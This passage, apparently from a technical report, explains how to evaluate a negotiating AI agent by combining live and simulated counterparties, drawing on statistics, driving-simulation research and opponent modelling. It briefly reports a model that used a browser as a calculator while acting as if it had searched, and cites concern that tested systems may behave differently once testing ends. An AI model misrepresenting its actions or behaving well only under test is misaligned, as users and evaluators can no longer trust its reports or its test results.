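The company has to estimate the correlation, and 50 pairs give only a rough estimate. If the correlation in those pairs is 0.3, the true value could easily be anywhere between 0.02 and 0.53. The exact weight matters little, though, because using 0.5 when 0.3 would be best raises the standard error only from $2.70 to $2.76. Choosing the weight from the same pairs also introduces a small bias, which the company can avoid by choosing it from an earlier pilot.

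Randomness limits how high the correlation can be. Suppose 60% of the variance in results comes from differences between scenarios and 40% from the randomness of the agents. Even a perfect copy of vendor B's agent would then have a correlation of only 0.6 with the original, because their random variation is independent. The company can't rerun B's agent in the same position, but it can run the model 20 times in each paired scenario and use the average, which raises the correlation to about 0.76. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) uses a similar method to train agents. It resets a simulator to each situation in the real data, tries the same action there several times, and gives the simulated part an adjustable weight.

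### Control variates and prediction-powered inference

Statisticians have long used this kind of correction, called *control variates*, to reduce noise in simulations. A control variate is a quantity that is correlated with the one of interest and whose average is known or easy to estimate. The simulated result is the control variate here.

*Prediction-powered inference* applies the idea to a few correct answers that are hard to obtain and many predictions that are easy to produce. To classify galaxies, for example, people label a small number of images as spiral or not, and a computer vision model labels every image, including those. The images with both labels give an estimate of the model's average error. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) describes the way this method reduces noise as a direct instance of control variates. In the packaging test, a live negotiation corresponds to a human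 label and a simulated one to a prediction.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied prediction-powered inference to robots that handle objects. They paired each real trial with a simulated one that had matching objects, positions and lighting. The combined method reached similar precision with 20% to 25% fewer real trials. The paper also gives an example in which the simulation was too unlike reality to help. To guard against this, it offers a hedged version that assigns three quarters of the permitted error rate to the combined estimate and one quarter to the real trials alone. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same paired estimate in another evaluation of robots, and *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) applies control variates to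 road safety.

A saving of 20% to 25% is useful, but far below the 59% in the example with a correlation of 0.8. It was also achieved with robots, which obey known physics, so the furniture maker should probably expect less from its first models of vendors. It should measure the correlation in a small pilot before paying for thousands of simulated runs.

### What the estimate takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the paired scenarios are a random sample of the deployment the company cares about. If Vendor B agrees to take part only in ordinary orders, without fraud, shortages or disputes, the pairs measure the models' error only in those orders, and the company has no reason to think that the same correction applies to the rest. It should report an estimate for ordinary orders and treat the others separately. The further simulated runs must also have the same mix of scenarios as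 the pairs. If the company has deliberately included a large number of fraudsters in its simulation, it can't put the resulting average straight into the formula.

The runs must also be independent. If B's agent remembers earlier negotiations, fifty runs contain less information than fifty with separate customers, and the true standard error is larger than the formula gives. The experiment has only three vendors. If the gap between live agents and their models varies from vendor to vendor with a standard deviation of $6, a sample of three adds a standard error of 6/√3, or about $3.46, to any conclusion about vendors in general. As with Project Swap's participants, extra runs with the same three vendors can't reduce this error.

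A live agent must stay the same throughout the test. If B updates its agent after 25 pairs, L is an average over two versions, one of which no longer exists.

If the company's engineers see that the model is $6 too generous and adjust it until it matches the 50 pairs, they need new pairs for the final estimate of its error. On the original pairs, L − P will be close to zero whether or not the model has improved elsewhere.

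### Real cars in virtual traffic

Researchers who test automated cars have developed mixed experiments further than anyone working on language-model agents, largely because crashes are rare. Showing that a car is as safe as a human driver could take hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary driving.

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, reduced this distance in a highway traffic simulation without a real car. They built virtual drivers from recordings of human driving in Michigan. At critical moments, their program picked the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash and made its dangerous manoeuvres more likely. It altered less than 2% of nearby vehicles' manoeuvres, and the rest of the traffic drove normally.

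Crashes were then far too common, so the researchers gave each one less weight. If a dangerous lane change has a natural probability of one in 10,000 and the program raises it to one in ten, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. This technique, called *importance sampling*, gives the same crash rate on average as ordinary traffic would. For a given precision, one simulated car needed about 500 times fewer tests and another about 6,000 times fewer, which saved roughly 10 million and 35 million miles of simulated driving, respectively.

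Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, tested a real Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware on two closed tracks in Michigan, a highway loop and a small imitation town called Mcity. The tracks had no other physical traffic. The car sent its position to a simulator, where virtual vehicles reacted to it, and the simulator sent their positions back by radio with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The car braked and steered to avoid the virtual vehicles.

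The researchers estimated the crash rate to within about 30% after 156 tests on the highway loop and 117 at Mcity. They calculated that ordinary traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million tests, about 100,000 times as many.

That figure needs some care because nobody ran the 25 million tests and, more importantly, the track tests used simplified models of human drivers. The researchers expected that even the accelerated method would take about 10,000 laps with their full driver models, which was too much work for an academic group. In simulations with the full models, the speed-up was between about 900-fold and 2,300-fold. The track tests are good evidence that a real car can interact with virtual traffic and that the weighting works in that setting, but the crash rates apply to simplified traffic and are weak evidence about public roads.

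This is also only half of a hybrid testbed. The tested agent is real, but the experimenters control every counterparty, as if the company in the packaging example had connected its actual buying agent to a market of simulated sellers. *VP-AutoTest* (2025), a later platform, is closer to a mixed population because its background vehicles can be virtual or physical. However, its algorithm makes them more aggressive when the tested car copes well, so they are not independent drivers with journeys of their own.

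Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, checked their virtual drivers against real accident records. Simulated human traffic at Mcity had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan data. A newer version of Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often as human drivers in this simulation. The tests also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout, and Autoware's developers then fixed the fault.

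The close match in crash rates supports the model of how human drivers crash into each other. It doesn't establish that those drivers would behave the same way around an automated car that stops without warning. On the track, Liu and colleagues drove several laps with virtual traffic and saw various crashes consistent with the simulation, but they did not estimate a separate crash rate from those laps. They also fed the positions of other vehicles directly to the driving software, as the 2023 study did, so the tests could not show whether the car would fail to detect a vehicle. They name realistic sensor data and realistic human behaviour over long periods as the main gaps between simulation and reality.

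### Why negotiation is harder than traffic

The 2021 study let each virtual driver choose from 33 actions each second: 31 levels of acceleration or braking, and a lane change to either side. A seller has far more options, because the next message can be almost anything.

The researchers could also assume that a driver's next action depends only on the current positions and speeds of a few nearby vehicles, and that drivers choose independently of each other within each second. These simplifications are reasonable for a highway. In a negotiation, however, the meaning of a 55-cent offer depends on whether the opening price was 56 cents or 80. The offer may also depend on stock levels and promises to other customers, which the buyer never sees.

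There is also far more data on driving. The study drew on a database covering 34.9 million miles of travel and found 14,000 lane changes in the part it used. Many drivers behave similarly enough for researchers to pool their records. The furniture maker has perhaps a few hundred messages from vendor B, and other vendors' messages may not predict B's behavior well.

About 91.5% of fatal injuries in American road crashes in 2018 occurred in crashes of one or two vehicles, so the researchers could adjust one driver at a time and still find most of the danger. A test that made one seller at a time behave badly would miss a cartel, because a cartel needs several sellers.

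The furniture maker can still use importance sampling for known kinds of fraud. If it estimates that one seller in 200 is a fraudster, it can make half of the simulated sellers fraudulent and count each resulting loss at a hundredth of its value. But if the true share is one in 50, the company will underestimate its fraud losses by a factor of four, however many simulations it runs.

### Safety factors

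Paired runs correct for the difference between simulated and live agents in the test, but not for the difference between the test and deployment. In deployment, the vendors' agents won't have a note saying that the customer is a test, and the buyer will encounter situations that the test didn't include. One response is to add a margin for this difference.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* recommends estimating an agent's failure rate in deployment by multiplying its failure rate in simulation by a *safety factor*. The factor should be larger when the tester has less confidence in the simulation's external validity. If the buying agent signs a bad contract in 2% of simulated negotiations and the company chooses a factor of 5, it should plan for 10% in deployment. The report advises small factors for well-validated simulations of constrained environments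 and large ones for complex real-world settings, but gives no specific values.

Paired runs give only a rough estimate of the ratio of live to simulated failure rates when there are just 50 live runs. Suppose the buyer signs a bad contract in 4% of simulated runs and in three of the 50 live ones, or 6%, which gives a ratio of 1.5. Three failures in 50 are compatible with a true live rate anywhere between about 1% and 17%, so the true ratio could be anything from 0.3 to 4. Rarer failures will usually not appear in 50 live runs.

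A factor is also useless when the simulation shows no failures, since zero times any number is zero. The company can instead multiply the factor by an upper limit on the simulated rate. If 1,000 independent runs contain no failure, that rate is probably below 0.3%, and a factor of 5 gives a limit of 1.5%. This still assumes that the failure can occur in the simulation. If no simulated seller ever forges a delivery note, more runs won't show whether the buyer would notice a forgery.

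One factor also cannot be used for every agent. In the opening example, the firm policy's savings were nine times as high in simulation as with the vendors, while the patient policy's were 1.2 times as high. Applying the same factor to both would leave the firm policy ahead. A policy that engineers have tuned heavily against the simulated sellers probably needs a larger margin than one they have not tuned that way.

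A large factor can also be a mistake. If the simulation is full of skilled fraudsters, the real failure rate may be lower than the simulated one, and a factor of 10 could lead the company to reject a buyer that is safer than its purchasing staff. Because almost any factor can be defended, the company should choose the factor before seeing the results, as with the scoring rule.

The same guidance recommends testing in stages: simplified simulations, isolated but realistic tests, a limited pilot, and then full deployment with monitoring. Testers should investigate any disagreement between one stage and the next before they continue. This lets the company replace a guessed factor with a measured one. If a pilot of 500 real orders produces ten bad contracts, the failure rate is about 2%, which the company can compare with the simulation's prediction. The pilot may understate the finished system's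 failure rate, though, because staff usually watch a pilot more closely.

For rare and expensive failures, even 500 orders are too few, so the company may do better to limit the size of each order than to keep refining the factor. A $1,000 cap per order limits the loss from each bad contract even if the estimated failure rate is wrong by a factor of ten.

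## Modelling an unknown counterparty

Paired runs work best when the model of vendor B behaves much like B. How close the match can be depends largely on how much B lets the company see.

### Four levels of access

At the lowest level of access, the company has only what B publishes, such as its agent card, price list and terms of sale. These describe what B's agent sells but contain little about how it haggles. Logs of past encounters are better because they show how the agent replied to whichever buyers approached it. With permission to query the live agent, the company can also ask questions that no earlier buyer asked. At the highest level, the company has a frozen copy of the agent that it can reset.

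| Access | Method | Input | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public descriptions | Prompted persona | An account of the vendor and its aims | The language model's habits replace the vendor's |
| A few logged encounters | Type-based modelling | A list of possible policies and some observed moves | The true policy is not on the list |
| Many logged encounters | Imitation | Situations paired with the vendor's replies | It fails in situations unlike those in the logs |
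| Permission to query, or a copy | Distillation | Replies to questions the company chose | It learns common behaviour better than rare behaviour |

Two of these methods are older than language-model agents. The 2017 survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* identifies seven main approaches. One is *policy reconstruction*, which rebuilds an agent's decision-making from its observed actions and includes imitation. Another is *type-based reasoning*, which assigns probabilities to a list of candidate policies.

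### Personas from public descriptions

A persona of vendor B would need B's catalogue, delivery terms and maximum discount. The engineer has to guess the maximum discount because B doesn't publish it. The language model supplies everything else, such as how soon to concede and whether to bluff.

Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from simulations of human users, not of companies' agents. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real people, using 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. Each simulator received the real users' goals and pursued them with an assistant. A language model then described how each user behaved, for example how they made requests and reacted to answers, and a clustering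 program sorted the descriptions into 500 groups.

If 3% of real users but only 0.5% of simulated ones fall into a group, the simulator produces too little of that group's behaviour. Mehri and colleagues summarised such differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 in coding and 0.020 in writing. The best simulators differed from real users by 0.246 in coding and 0.411 in writing, about nine and 20 times as much. The writing figure may understate the gap, since that simulator had trained on WildChat. The best prompted model differed by 0.466 in writing.

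Gemini 3.1 Pro matched real coders most closely, but it rarely produced the curt messages and flat orders they send, and it added greetings and thanks that they usually leave out. Mixing its conversations with GPT-5.4's only reduced the coding gap to 0.226.

Unrealistic behaviour by simulated users seems to affect test results. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for airlines and shops. They then ran the same tasks and agent with 31 simulators. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It did better with most general-purpose simulators than with people. These simulators tended to give all the details at once and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake.

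The error can also go the other way. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) tested 18 of the shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks that the agent had never completed with a simulated user, it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with Americans. On tasks that it had completed 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded in only 39.0%. The average gap between simulated and real success rates across difficulty levels was 15.1 percentage points. Some of this pattern may be chance, because the study sorted tasks by difficulty using only five simulated runs each, and an agent that fails a task five times may still be able to complete it.

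The gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a simulator can be tolerable for one group and much worse for another. Changing only the language model behind the simulated user also moved the agent's success rate across all the shopping tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

### Do detailed personas help?

The evidence on this is mixed. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine AI assistants on maths tutoring and document writing. It then checked whether ratings of the assistants based on simulated conversations agreed with people's own ratings. Giving the simulator a detailed profile of each user raised the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing.

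However, a language model had extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator was meant to stand in for, so the profile contained hints about how that conversation went. The furniture maker has no such hints about next month's negotiations with B.

Zhou and colleagues tried a persona prompt based on their findings about how people behave. In a small trial of 50 tasks, it brought some of GPT-5-mini's behaviour closer to people's, but the overall resemblance fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The average gap between simulated and real success rates across difficulty levels grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

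The two results are compatible, partly because the studies measured different things. Dou and colleagues tested whether simulated users favour the same assistants as real users do, while Zhou and colleagues also compared success rates. A simulator that is equally lenient with every assistant can rank them correctly and still exaggerate how well they perform. The furniture maker could use such a simulator to choose between a firm buyer and a patient one, but not to set its packaging budget.

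The sizes of these errors don't carry over to vendor B. B's agent probably runs on a language model, so a persona may copy its tone more easily than a person's. But B's agent has instructions to protect B's margins, and a persona that tends to agree may give discounts that B would refuse. Modelling B is also harder in one respect, because the model has to respond as one particular agent would in each situation, while a user simulator can succeed by getting the mix of users right. As with user simulators, a plausible persona needs checking against the real counterparty, and the company should especially suspect that it is too easy to negotiate with.

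### Weighing a list of types

After a few encounters, the company can correct its guesses. In type-based modelling, it lists several complete policies that B's agent might follow, gives each a starting probability, and updates the probabilities after every move.

Suppose the list has three types. A firm seller responds to an offer with a concession 10% of the time, a conceding seller 60% of the time, and a retaliating seller, which punishes low bids, 30% of the time. The company considers the three equally likely at first. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a type is

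P(type | moves) = P(type) × P(moves | type) / total,

where the total adds up the same product for all the types. If B's agent concedes twice, and the two concessions are independent once the type is known, the calculation is as follows.

| Type | Starting probability | Chance of two concessions | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 1/3 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Conceding | 1/3 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.120 | 0.78 |
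| Retaliating | 1/3 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.030 | 0.20 |

The chance that the seller will respond to the next offer with a concession is now 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.78 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.3, or about 53%, up from 33% at the start. To simulate the seller, the coordinator draws one type at the start of each run, using the new probabilities, and keeps it for the whole negotiation. Drawing a new type for every message would produce an erratic seller that matches none of the three types.

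The calculation ignores useful information if the company knows which offers were low. Suppose the retaliating seller concedes to 60% of reasonable offers and never to a low one, so it concedes to 30% of all offers if half are low. The other two types react to both kinds alike. If both of the buyer's offers were reasonable, the concessions are equally likely under the conceding and retaliating types, and each type has a probability of 0.49. Any number of further reasonable offers will leave them tied. If B then refuses one low bid, the probability of the retaliating type rises to 0.70 and that of the conceding type falls to 0.28. Permission to query B is so useful because a company that has only logs from buyers who never bid low can't find out whether B retaliates.

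### When the true type is missing

Suppose B's agent follows a fourth policy. It concedes after each of the buyer's first five offers and refuses all later ones. After four negotiations of ten offers each, the company has seen 20 concessions and 20 refusals. Bayes' rule gives the conceding type a probability of about 94%, because the probabilities of the three listed types must sum to 1 and this type fits the data best.

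The resulting model predicts a 58% chance of concession at every offer, which is close to the true average of 50% but wrong at every point in the negotiation. A buyer that practises against this model will learn to hold out for a sixth concession that the real counterparty never makes. More data of the same kind would only make the company more confident in the wrong type.

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) studies when the probabilities assigned to a list of possible types become correct. Its correctness results assume that the list includes every true type, and it treats incomplete or incorrect lists as a separate problem. The survey of agent modelling also covers methods for testing whether a model fits at all, not only which model fits best.

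A simple test of this kind would detect the fourth policy. If a seller's chance of conceding stays constant and it concedes in five of ten offers, the chance that all five concessions come first is 1 in 252. B's agent did this four times in a row. The company should therefore add a type whose behaviour changes during the negotiation and redo the calculation.

### Imitating logged behaviour

With enough logs, the company can train a program to learn the policy instead of writing a list. In *behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation, the program receives many situations, each paired with what the real agent did next, and learns to predict the action from the situation. For vendor B, the situation would be the order and the conversation so far, and the action would be B's next message.

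Behaviour cloning usually fails because of *distribution shift*. A small mistake puts the clone in a situation the original never reached, so it has no examples to follow, makes a bigger mistake, and drifts further. If a cloned seller goes wrong in 5% of its messages, it will go wrong at least once in 64% of 20-message negotiations.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, showed both the value and the weakness of cloned partners. They used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people, then trained one model of a human player on half of the recordings and a second on the other half. Some AI agents trained with copies of themselves, and others with the first human model. The second model then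 stood in for the human in the tests.

Agents trained with their own copies did very well together and far worse with the human model. In one kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and waited there uselessly while their partner filled the other. Agents trained with a human model did better. When 60 real people replaced the human model, these agents beat the ones trained with copies in three of the five kitchens and roughly equalled the best of them in the other two.

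The advantage was smaller with real people than with the human model. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is because people learned to work around the awkward agents, which the cloned players could not do. Some clones also kept walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random step whenever they got stuck. A planning program did well when it had an exact model of its partner, but got stuck in loops when it relied on the model trained on the other half of the recordings.

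It is less clear how much a wrong model would hurt in a negotiation. As Carroll and colleagues explain, preparing for a perfect opponent is safe in a purely competitive game, because an opponent's mistakes can only help you. In a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected move can ruin the plan. Negotiation has elements of both, since buyer and seller both want a deal but disagree about the price. A buyer that prepares for the toughest possible seller will rarely overpay, but it may walk away from deals that B would have accepted.

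### Human proxies in Hanabi

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built stronger imitations of people for the card game Hanabi. Players work as a team, see everyone's cards except their own, and give each other hints. The maximum score is 25, and three mistakes reduce the score to zero.

The researchers first cloned human play from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games. The clones were fragile, and in the three-player version they scored zero in about 71% of games with each other. The researchers then let them improve by playing, with a penalty for moving too far from the cloned style. The resulting *human proxies* scored zero in only 0.3% of three-player games. In the two-player version, they predicted a real player's next move 63% of the time, which was three to eight percentage points worse than the clones.

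The proxies serve as test partners for other researchers' agents. To stop entrants from tuning their agents to the proxies, the organisers keep the proxies on their own servers and allow each entrant a single run of 1,000 games. They also give entrants records of only 3,079 human games, because human data is scarce in most applications.

With so little data, imitation did very badly. In the two-player version, an agent cloned from the released games averaged 2.12 points with the proxies, while an agent that used no human data but had learned to avoid private conventions averaged 21.04. The furniture maker, with perhaps a few hundred messages from B, has less data than these entrants and should not expect much from pure imitation. It may do better to make the buyer robust against many kinds of seller than to tune it to a poor clone of one seller.

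Dizdarević and colleagues checked the proxies against human records but had not yet had people play with them, which they call the ultimate validation. The earlier *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) did test its agents with people. Two agents that had learned from human games outperformed human experts when paired with a varied group of unfamiliar people. The training games all came from one website that experts tended not to use. Vendor B's logs could have a similar bias, for example if they contain mostly small buyers.

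### Replaying logs with a new agent

Logs can be useful even without a model of the counterparty. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes a method OpenAI used to estimate how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. The researchers cut off real conversations after a user message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

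Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, in predicting how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2.

The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because a very simple forecast also did well. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their method with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Their method was better in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. It was more useful in the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, giving the closer forecast in eight of them.

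Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the real product, not from using conversations with an older model. But the age of the logs still mattered, as the average error was a factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 with WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024.

The furniture maker could cut off 300 logged negotiations with B at random points and have the new buying agent write the next message. This would show whether the agent reveals its price limit in realistic situations, but it wouldn't show how B would reply, which is also a limitation of shadow deployment. In early trials, Williams and colleagues found little benefit from simulating further turns, but that may not hold for haggling.

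The same study also suggests a way to improve a persona. To simulate coding tasks in which models related to ChatGPT call software tools, the researchers had a language model generate the tools' responses. A second model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could consult the original run, the project's files, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. A persona of B could similarly search an archive of B's past replies before answering. The improvement would probably be smaller, because a tool call usually has one correct response while B can reply in many ways.

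### Distillation from queries or a copy

Distillation resembles imitation, except that the company chooses the situations. It writes a varied set of them, including shortages, complaints and very low bids, sends them to B's agent, and trains a small model on the replies. It then runs the buyer against that model and notes any positions that the training set didn't cover. It sends those positions to B's agent and retrains the model on the new replies. Carroll and colleagues suggest a similar cycle for human models, with new human data collected as the AI agent changes.

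Rare behaviour is still slow to learn. If B's agent does something in 1% of situations and the small model needs 20 examples to learn it, the company must send about 2,000 random queries. At 60 messages an hour, that takes about 33 hours. The company can shorten this by focusing on situations where it expects the behaviour, but only if it has thought of those situations. It should also get B's permission to train on the answers, not just to ask the questions.

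A copy of B's agent makes distillation much more precise. If the copy concedes in 600 of 1,000 runs from the same position, the true rate is almost certainly between 57% and 63%, and the small model can learn that rate instead of the live agent's single yes or no. A company that has the copy can often use it directly, but distillation is worthwhile if the copy is slow or expensive to run, or if B lends it for only a week.

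There is little evidence that a distilled model can stand in for a commercial agent, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* lists this among the problems for new research.

### Checking the model

The company should keep some encounters out of the model's training and test how well the model predicts them. If it has 200 logged negotiations, it can train on the first 150 and test on the last 50. Holding back individual messages would make the test too easy, because the model could learn the final price from the rest of the same negotiation. Testing on the latest negotiations also shows how quickly the model goes out of date.

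The company needs to compare the result with a crude forecast, such as assuming that B will repeat what it did last time, which Williams and colleagues found surprisingly hard to beat. It also needs to consider how much B's own behaviour varies. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, separate groups of people scored 92.7 out of 100 for resemblance to each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0. The company can compare two batches of B's real negotiations in the same way, and shouldn't expect its model to resemble B more closely than those batches resemble each other.

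A model that predicts a counterparty's moves well can still be a poor stand-in for it. Among the two-player Hanabi entrants that made predictions, the clone that scored 2.12 points was the best at predicting human moves, so a team choosing by prediction alone would have picked a model that failed in play. The model therefore has to be tested in whole negotiations, preferably with buyers that did not produce the logs.

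The last condition matters because the company builds the model to test new buyers. If the logs come from patient buyers, the model may match B's behaviour well with the patient policy and badly with the firm one. In the earlier example, the models were wrong by one percentage point for the patient policy and seven for the firm one. A few live negotiations with a deliberately different buyer would reveal such a gap. A second model trained on separate logs, like the second human model in *Overcooked*, is an easier check, but Carroll and colleagues warn that their two models were probably closer to each other than to a real person.

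Finally, the company should compare outcomes as well as wording. A model can write exactly like B and still accept a price that B would refuse. When Mehri and colleagues compared raw conversations instead of descriptions of behaviour, every simulator looked close to real users, because the conversations shared topics and vocabulary. By contrast, *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) says that an earlier simulation of agents negotiating for consumers and merchants looked mainly at final prices and profits and neglected the interaction.

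An average outcome can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the buyer saves 6% with B on ordinary orders and 2% during shortages, while the model predicts 4% for both. If the two kinds of order are equally common, both averages are 4%, even though the model is off by two percentage points every time. The company should compare the results separately for each kind of order, as Seshadri and colleagues did for each level of difficulty. If the model is accurate for ordinary orders but wrong during shortages, the company can still use it for ordinary orders.

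## What a counterparty model cannot capture

Suppose the furniture maker's model of vendor B predicts held-out negotiations well. The company can then calculate an upper limit on the error in its predicted savings, but the limit depends on a condition that the company cannot verify from logs, no matter how many it collects.

### How small errors add up

The calculation needs a measure of how far the model is from B's agent at a single point in a negotiation. A common measure is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the model and B's agent give to each action. If, after a certain offer, B's agent concedes 60% of the time, refuses 30% of the time and ends the talks 10% of the time, while the model's figures are 62%, 29% and 9%, the differences add up to four percentage points and the distance is 0.02.

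Suppose the distance is at most e after every possible *history*, meaning everything that has happened in the negotiation so far. Two copies of the negotiation run side by side, one with B's agent as the seller and one with the model. While the copies have the same history, the two sellers' action probabilities are within e of each other, so the random draws can be arranged to make both sellers take the same action with probability at least 1 − e. When they do, the histories still match. Given the same random draws, the buyer then makes the same reply in both copies, and the argument applies again to the seller's next move.

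After H moves by the seller, the two copies are therefore still identical with a probability of at least (1 − e)^H. Identical negotiations have identical results. The others can differ by at most R, the gap between the best and worst possible results. It follows that

error in J ≤ R × (1 − (1 − e)^H).

With e = 0.02, 20 seller moves and a range of $100, the limit is about $33.

An error this large is possible. Suppose that the model never ends the talks, that B's agent ends them 2% of the time whenever it is due to reply, and that the company loses a $100 gain if the talks break down. B's agent will then break off about a third of negotiations that require 20 replies from it, and the model will overstate the company's average gain by about $33. Most errors will be much smaller, because many differences between a model and its original don't affect the price, and others cancel out.

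The derivation assumes nothing about the buyer, so the limit covers buyers that B's agent has never met, which is what the company needs. But the limit is too loose for most decisions. If the model overestimates the firm policy's result by $33 and underestimates the patient policy's by $33, it can rank them in the wrong order even when their true results are almost $66 apart. To bring the limit down to $5, the distance would have to be no more than about a quarter of a percentage point after every history.

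Free text makes this even harder. "We could do 55 cents" and "55 cents would work for us" count as different messages, so a model that makes the same offers as B but words them differently has a distance from B close to 1. The company can group messages by content, but the limit then holds only for a buyer that ignores wording. Some customers' agents in Magentic Marketplace did not ignore it, since they were deceived by invented awards.

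### Offers that nobody has made

Logs can't establish that the condition holds "after every history". Suppose the lowest bid in the company's records of vendor B is 48 cents a box. Those records fit both a seller that answers any bid with a counteroffer and a seller that counters bids of 45 cents or more but closes the customer's account after any lower bid. The two sellers behave identically in every recorded negotiation, so no method of fitting a model to the records can tell them apart. Against a buyer that opens at 40 cents, the distance between them is 1 at the first reply, and the limit on the error is the full $100.

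Holding back some negotiations for testing doesn't help, because they came from the same buyers. A model trained on the records will still respond to a 40-cent bid, probably with a counteroffer, since the records include counteroffers at 48 cents. Nothing in the reply will show that it is a guess. The coordinator can at least flag every run in which the buyer bids below the lowest bid on record. If most of the firm policy's simulated savings come from flagged runs, they reflect the model's guesses more than B's behavior.

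*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) analyses situations in which untested beliefs of this sort can be wrong without anyone finding out. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player does what is best given its beliefs, which are correct about everything that actually happens but may be false about what would happen otherwise. If the furniture maker believes that B is touchy below 48 cents, it will never bid 47, and its records will never contain evidence against the belief. If B would in fact have sold at 44 cents, the company overpays by $800 on every order of 20,000 boxes.

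Even records that contain some unusual behaviour can mislead. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) imagines two countries that attract foreign investors by granting them monopolies. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investors all go to the other, so the data suggest that refusing is ruinous. If both refused at once, the investors would have nowhere better to go and would invest anyway, and total welfare would be higher than with the monopolies. In the packaging market, the records might show that B drops any single customer who demands free delivery, but they can't show what B would do if 20 copies of the buying agent all demanded it.

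### Three hundred quiet negotiations

Other behaviour is missing from the records only because it is rare. If B's agent does something harmful in a share f of negotiations, and the negotiations are independent, the chance of seeing no such failure in 300 is (1 − f)^300. This falls to 5% when f is about 1%, so 300 negotiations without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate. A company that runs 5,000 negotiations a year could still have about 50 failures. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 negotiations without a failure.

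The calculation holds only if the negotiations are independent. If the harmful behaviour comes from a software fault that a vendor's agent either has or lacks, 300 negotiations with three vendors amount to a sample of three. When none of the three shows the fault, the 95% upper limit on the share of vendors whose agents have it is 63%.

For test results to predict later behaviour, the failure rate also has to stay constant. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) describes HP printers that accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing but were programmed to start rejecting them several months after a firmware update. A tester could have printed any number of pages in the first month after the update without seeing a rejection.

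A counterparty model trained on 300 negotiations without the harmful behaviour will probably never produce it, but the company can add it by hand. If each failure costs $2,000, adding failures at the upper limit of 1% lowers the expected result by $20 per negotiation. The company can then check whether its preferred policy still beats the alternatives.

### The Lucas critique

Even if the company had seen all of B's policy, B might still change it in response to a change in the company's own policy. The economist Robert Lucas raised this objection, now called the *Lucas critique*, to the economic forecasting of the 1970s. Governments were estimating how people behaved under one policy and assuming they would behave the same way under another.

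Fudenberg and Levine give the example of a peasant who can eat a stock of seed corn, worth one unit, or plant it and harvest four. The ruler takes one unit of the harvest in peacetime and all four in wartime, and there is war half the time. The peasant plants, because planting leaves one and a half units on average and eating the seed gives only one. An econometrician who studies the records finds that low taxes bring in one unit and high taxes bring in four, and advises the ruler to charge the high tax every year. The peasant then expects to keep nothing from planting and eats the seed, so the ruler's income falls to zero.

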